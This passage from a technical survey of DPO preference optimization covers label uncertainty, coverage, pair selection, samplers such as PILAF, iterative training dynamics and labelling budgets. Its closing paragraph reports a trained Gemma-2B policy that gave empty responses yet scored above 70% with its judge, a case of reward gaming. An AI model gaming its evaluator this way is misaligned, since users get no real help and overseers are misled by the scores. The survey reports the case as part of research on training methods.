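This is lowest where σ(m) = 1 − γ/α, if γ/α is below one half. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the best margin is 0.69. When both labels remain, the best margin is zero.

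These targets limit the damage from a few misleading labels, but they also cause a bias. If judges truly prefer a response with probability 0.95, the correct margin is 2.94, and a policy that fits the target of 0.69 exactly is too cautious however many unlabelled pairs it trains on. Liu and colleagues prove this formally. In a specially built Bradley-Terry problem where the policy class contains the ideal policy, and for suitable pilot samples, the shortfall in penalized value is at least a constant times

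d/n_opt + (1 − 2γ/α)²(γ + 1/n_cal),

with a probability of at least 1/16. Here d measures the complexity of the policy class, n_opt is the number of unlabelled pairs, and n_cal is the number of calibration labels. Adding unlabelled pairs removes only the first term. With α = 0.3 and γ = 0.1, the second never falls below 0.011 times the constant.

The upper bound has a matching d/n_opt term, so this part of the analysis is tight. But the bound also contains a coefficient that measures how well errors on the data control errors elsewhere, taken as the worst case over every policy in the class. LatentCP-DPO is therefore pessimistic mainly about uncertain labels. Unlike χPO's guarantee, its guarantee doesn't reduce the coverage requirement to one good policy.

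The main experiments also do not measure over-optimization. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on rankings of six responses from the Nectar dataset and measured how many of the 720 possible rankings a prediction set had to contain. LatentCP-DPO's sets were 2.8% smaller than DPO's on average, and it ranked 66.6% of pairs correctly, compared with 66.5% for DPO. These runs used α = 0.30 and γ = 0.20, which would make every best margin zero if each prompt had only two responses.

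### Where the responses came from

Many preference datasets contain responses from models whose output probabilities the developer can't compute. UltraFeedback, for example, includes answers from GPT-4. On such data, χPO measures coverage against the wrong distribution, because it uses the reference model in place of the models that wrote the responses.

Barla and colleagues tested the effect of a mismatch between the reference model and the data distribution, using three responses, the second of which was the best. The data distribution gave them probabilities of 0.04, 0.93 and 0.03. When the reference model matched these probabilities, χPO and PEPO both beat DPO. They then used a reference model that gave the best response a probability of 0.00025 and one of the bad responses 0.9995. A policy that always gives the best response has a coverage coefficient of 1.1 under the data but 4,000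 under this reference model. χPO treated the best response as if the data barely covered it and chose a bad one, while PEPO still found the best. This mismatch is extreme, but χPO is generally biased against good responses that are common in the data and rare under the reference model.

A developer can reduce the mismatch by fine-tuning the reference model on the dataset's responses, both chosen and rejected. The fine-tuned model is still only an estimate of the data distribution, and the coverage coefficient is sensitive to small errors in the estimated probabilities of rare responses.

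| Method | What it must know about the responses | Coverage the guarantee needs | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Nothing | Every policy | – |
| DPO + supervised loss | Samples from a known policy that the data cover well | One good policy | Convex reward class |
| χPO | That the reference model wrote them | One good policy | Bradley-Terry preferences |
| PEPO | Nothing | One good policy | Tabular policies |
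| LatentCP-DPO | A supply of unlabelled pairs from the same source | Every policy in the class | Bias from the uncertainty ranges |

LatentCP-DPO doesn't need the probabilities of the responses, and a developer can supply the unlabelled pairs by setting aside part of the dataset and ignoring its labels. Barla and colleagues identify as an open problem finding a DPO-like method for general policy classes that needs coverage of only one good policy and doesn't require knowing what wrote the data.

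## Choosing which responses to compare

A developer who is still collecting labels can decide which responses the judge compares. Even if every label is correct, this choice can change which policy minimizes the population loss, how precisely a given number of labels determines that policy, and how many training steps it takes to reach it.

### The optimum and the variance

If preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, DPO's optimum is π∗ for any mix of pairs that connects all the responses, as long as the policy class contains π∗. If it doesn't, uneven pair counts can make the policy worse than the reference model, as in the earlier three-response example.

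If preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the mix of sampled responses can change which response ranks first. Sampling the best response more often can correct the order. Suppose judges prefer A to B and A to C with probability 0.6 each, and B to C with probability 0.95, so A beats both of the others. If the developer samples all three equally often, A's win rate is 0.57 and B's is 0.62, so both IPO and DPO rank B first. If 80% of the sampled responses are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, A's win rate is 0.52 and B's is 0.47, so A ranks first. Chen, He and colleagues prove that no fixed sampling distribution makes IPO rank a response that beats every other first for all possible preferences. For any given preferences some distribution does, but finding it requires knowing the preferences.

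The choice of pairs affects the variance of the estimate even when it doesn't change the optimum. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) shows that, however the pairs are chosen, the information in a label is p(1 − p)·ggᵀ, where p is the preference probability and g is the difference between the gradients of the two responses' rewards. A label is therefore most informative when the two responses have similar rewards but very different reward gradients.

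These two aims conflict when the responses differ mainly in quality. Suppose the reward is θ times a quality score, the true θ is 1, and the two responses' scores differ by d. Each label's information about θ is then d²σ(d)σ(−d), which is 0.06 at d = 0.5, peaks at 0.44 near d = 2.4, and falls to 0.005 at d = 10. In the most informative comparison, the better response wins about 92% of the time.

### Offline, iterative and online DPO

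Offline DPO trains on a dataset collected in advance. Iterative DPO trains in a few large rounds. In each round, the current policy generates responses to the prompts, a judge labels pairs of responses, and the policy trains on those pairs. Online DPO does this at every training step, so each batch is on-policy, meaning that it comes from the current policy. The reference model can stay fixed throughout or change between rounds.

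Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why it helps to sample new pairs from the current policy. Each round moves the policy closer to π∗, so its samples cover π∗'s responses better and the next labels are more useful. They assume Bradley-Terry preferences and a policy class that is linear in known features and contains π∗. If each batch is larger than a threshold that depends on coverage, the number of labels needed for an error of ε grows like log(1/ε). In the worst case, any method that uses only pairs from the initial policy needs a number of labels that grows like 1/ε².

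The logarithmic rate can't hold for arbitrarily small errors. Even for one pair with a preference probability of 0.73, estimating the reward gap with a standard error of ε takes about 5/ε² labels, whichever policy generated the responses. The advantage must therefore come early, when poor coverage is still the main obstacle.

Kim, Yun and colleagues also propose using a G-optimal design, which minimizes the largest uncertainty about any prediction, to plan the comparisons before training. Their version for preferences needs only two rounds and does not depend on coverage. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) argue that the classical design criteria don't suit preference data and report that their own selection methods need fewer labels on real and synthetic datasets.

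### Linear and quadratic convergence

Shi, Zhou and Du (*The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, 2025) isolate how the choice of responses affects training speed by assuming exact gradients, without sampling error. Let Δr be the true reward difference on a pair and m the margin. DPO's gradient contains σ(Δr) − σ(m), which is approximately σ′(m)(Δr − m), where σ′(m) = σ(m)σ(−m) is the slope of the sigmoid. This slope is small when the margin is large, so training corrects the margin's error on those pairs slowly.

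A sampler can compensate by choosing each pair in proportion to

1/σ′(m) = 2 + e^m + e^(−m).

A mixture of two kinds of pairs does this. Drawing both responses uniformly gives the constant 2. Drawing one response in proportion to exp(implicit reward) and the other in proportion to exp(−implicit reward) gives the exponentials. The slope then cancels, and one step of the right size removes all the error except a remainder proportional to the square of the error.

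With only two responses and a true difference of 1, the error in the margin falls as follows.

| Step | Uniform sampler | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.076 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.003 | 0.0000004 |

The uniform sampler converges linearly, so each step removes a roughly constant share of the error. The mixture converges quadratically, roughly doubling the number of correct digits at each step. But two responses form only one pair, so the mixture's advantage comes entirely from giving that pair more weight as the margin grows. With exact gradients, reweighting the loss would work just as well as changing the sampler.

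Shi, Zhou and Du prove that after T steps the error in every reward difference is at most 0.588^T with the uniform sampler and 0.611^(2^T − 1) with the mixture. After five steps these bounds are 0.07 and 0.0000002. They also give a three-response example in which the uniform sampler converges no faster than linearly. The upper bounds assume that each response has a separate score, rewards are between 0 and 1, training starts at the reference model, and the learning rate is set to a particular value.

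Noisy gradients remove most of this advantage. The error is then provably at most 14 times the noise level if the noise is below 1/576 and the sampler rejects some pairs with margins above 1. Shi, Zhou and Du do not determine how badly uniform sampling performs with noise. In their language-model experiments, a practical version of the mixture improved on ordinary DPO by 7.4% on a safety dataset and 5.4% on a set of general prompts.

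### PILAF

Uniform sampling over all possible texts would produce gibberish, so PILAF applies the same correction around the current policy π_θ. In half the pairs, both responses come from π_θ. In the other half, one comes from π⁺ and one from π⁻, where

π⁺ ∝ π_θ · (π_θ/π_ref)^β and π⁻ ∝ π_θ · (π_ref/π_θ)^β.

The first policy goes further in the direction that training has taken, and the second goes part of the way back to the reference model. RLHF's gradient averages the errors in reward differences over pairs from the current policy. Cancelling the sigmoid's slope on such pairs therefore makes DPO's gradient a multiple of the gradient of the true penalized objective, plus a remainder.

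If all rewards lie between −R and R, the remainder is at most a constant times

(1 + e^(2R)) · E[(Δr − m)²].

The approximation is therefore good only when the implicit reward is already close to the true one. Large rewards make the guarantee much weaker, because the first factor grows from 8 at R = 1 to about 22,000 at R = 5. If the policy class is too small, the squared error may never become small, as in the earlier example with rewards of 12, 12 and 0. At the start of training, π_θ equals π_ref and PILAF is identical to ordinary sampling, so it does not help when the implicit reward is least accurate.

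The version for language models departs further from the theorem. The exact scheme uses π⁺ and π⁻ in more than half the pairs when implicit rewards vary between responses. If these rewards were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 2, the share would be 98%. Feng and colleagues fix this share at one half, arguing that β is small. They also apply the formulas token by token, without the soft values that an exact calculation would need. If a token has probability 0.6 under the policy and 0.5 under the reference model, and there is only one alternative token, π⁺ gives it probability 0.61 and π⁻ gives it 0.59 at β = 0.1. These small changes add up over a long response.

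They trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's dialogue prompts with β = 0.1. A reward model supplied the labels and also scored the results.

| Source of the two responses | Iterative: reward | KL | Objective | Online: reward | KL | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both from current policy | −10.16 | 35.2 | −13.68 | −4.96 | 21.5 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 by implicit reward | −10.13 | 32.4 | −13.37 | −5.54 | 12.4 | −6.77 |
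| Current policy and reference | −10.51 | 22.9 | −12.80 | −6.42 | 16.5 | −8.07 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.0 | −12.30 | −4.88 | 15.4 | −6.42 |

(The paper prints −8.96 for the online objective in the third row, but its reward and KL figures give −8.07.) PILAF had the best objective value in both settings, and in the iterative one it matched the other methods' final rewards with about 40% less training. Generating a pair with PILAF takes 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary sampling. In the online setting, most of PILAF's lead over ordinary sampling comes from a lower KL divergence, since the rewards are almost equal.

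### Better responses

A simpler way to improve the data is to replace the chosen responses with better ones. Kim, Bai and colleagues analyze this in a model where a response is a single number, the reward is minus its squared distance from a target, and the policy is a normal distribution. They compare ordinary pairs with pairs in which one response is the best of K samples.

The benefit of best-of-K sampling depends on how far the policy is from the target. With a very large K, the best sample lands almost on the target. If the target is then three standard deviations from the policy's mean, the loss is five times as curved as with ordinary pairs, which speeds up training. If the policy is centred on the target, the loss is half as curved as with ordinary pairs. Best-of-K sampling should therefore help most in early rounds.

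In an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, UltraFeedback's chosen responses were replaced with the model's own best samples, as judged by a reward model. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original pairs 52.7% of the time. A second round, with samples from the improved policy, produced a policy that beat the first-round policy 52.1% of the time and the original policy 58.6% of the time. The second-round policy also had more training, so better responses may not explain the whole gain.

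### When a model supplies its own comparisons

In iterative training, each policy influences the data used to train the next. Chen, He and colleagues study this feedback for IPO, assuming every round reaches its exact optimum. Let λ be the share of responses sampled from the current policy, with the rest coming from a fixed source. Let α measure how closely the reference model follows the policy, from 0 (the reference stays fixed) to 1 (the latest policy becomes the reference).

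Consistent preferences can make the policy collapse onto one response. Suppose judges prefer the first of two responses with probability 0.73, β = 0.1, and the original reference model gives both equal probability. With a fixed reference, the policy gives the first response 91% of the time in every round. At α = 0.5, this rises to 99%. At α = 1, its log-odds grow by 2.3 each round without limit.

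With more responses, on-policy sampling can increase the concentration. Weak responses lose to all the good ones, so comparisons with them barely distinguish the good ones from each other. As the policy improves, it generates stronger responses for comparison, and the gaps between the top responses widen. In the model studied by Kim, Bai and colleagues, using each round's policy as the next reference also narrows the policy. With β = 1 and an initial variance of 1, the variance falls to 1/3 after one round and 1/21 after ten.

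Cyclic preferences can make the policy oscillate. Take the earlier cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the policy mostly answers A, its comparisons mostly involve A, and C tends to win them. The next policy shifts towards C, the one after that shifts towards B, and so on. With a fixed uniform reference and fully on-policy sampling, the results of Chen, He and colleagues imply that the policy keeps oscillating when β is below about 0.096 and always converges when β is above 0.144. At α = 0.9, the policy oscillates when β is below 0.22, and at α = 1 it oscillates for every β. A developer can restore stability by raising β, keeping the reference closer to a fixed model, or mixing in responses from a fixed source.

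They tested this on preference tables built from scores in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated responses. Of these tables, 118 contained cycles and 4,924 were strongly transitive. Less anchoring produced stronger oscillations in the tables with cycles and more concentrated policies in the strongly transitive ones. These were simulations of the update formula with four responses per prompt, so they don't show how quickly a language model would collapse. The paper derives similar results for DPO.

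### Spending a labelling budget

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that each human-labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70, so 60,000 labels cost $6,000 to $42,000. Generating responses is much cheaper. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) therefore treats choosing pairs as an experimental design problem, where the aim is to choose the n pairs to label that produce the best DPO policy. Developers commonly generate a few responses to each prompt, then label either one pair or all of them. With four responses, labelling every pair takes six labels, which the developer could instead have used on six different prompts.

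A rough calculation from survey sampling suggests that labelling more prompts is better than collecting more labels per pair. Suppose the developer wants to estimate the average true margin, which varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. With k labels on each pair and n in total, the variance of the estimate is about (k + 5)/n. Collecting ten labels per pair therefore takes 2.5 times as many labels in total as collecting one per pair for the same precision. Repeated labels still help show whether judges disagree on a particular pair.

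The choice of prompts also matters, because the policy learns little from a prompt whose responses are all about equally good. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) ranks prompts by how much preference probabilities vary between pairs of responses, and reports that DPO on the top 10% did better than DPO on the full human-labelled dataset.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report the largest comparison of selection rules. Thirty open-weight models answered each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the answers, and a model judge compared them. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives gains in percentage points, with the DPO gain averaged over four benchmarks.

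| Rule for choosing the pair | Answers judged per prompt | Gain from DPO | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are probably among the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Probable best with probable worst | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Highest and lowest of all 30 | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
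| Qwen3 32B with Qwen3 0.6B | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Pairs with a wide quality gap work best for DPO here. With the rules that favor such gaps, 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat 60,000 random ones. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the most informative pairs have a clear winner. It also helps that one label is usually enough to rank such a pair correctly. Much of the gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where pairing the probable best response with the probable worst added 25.9 points, compared with 5.5 on school mathematics. The method reduces only the number of labels needed, since it generates 30 responses to every prompt.

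The label-free Qwen pairs, the same kind Olmo 3 used, gave the largest DPO gain, but they did much worse with IPO and SimPO and produced a poor reward model.

When all the responses come from one model, a wider score gap between the two responses in a pair does not always improve DPO. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that when the highest-scoring sample is paired with the lowest, drawing more samples eventually stops improving DPO. This may be because extreme scores increasingly reflect the reward model's mistakes.

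Active selection also did poorly in online training. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) picked the prompts where the policy was most uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. They compared this method with random selection, using the same number of labels for each. With GPT-5-mini judging harmlessness, the win rates against the supervised model were as follows.

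| Model | Random | Active selection |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Active selection did slightly better on general benchmarks, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, but each cycle took 181 seconds instead of 9. The results probably differ from those of Melikidze and colleagues partly because samples from one policy vary less than answers from 30 models, so choosing among them helps less. Also, when the gap in implicit reward is large, the policy already ranks the pair confidently, so DPO's gradient is weak if the judge agrees with that ranking.

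Active selection helped most when a weak judge made training unstable. With Gemma-2B and a 7-billion-parameter safety reward model, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points over three runs, with a standard deviation of 15.9, while active selection left it unchanged. The judge's win rate can be misleading in this setting. Oh and colleagues found that by step 500, Gemma-2B gave an empty response to all 16 prompts they checked, even though its win rate was above 70%.
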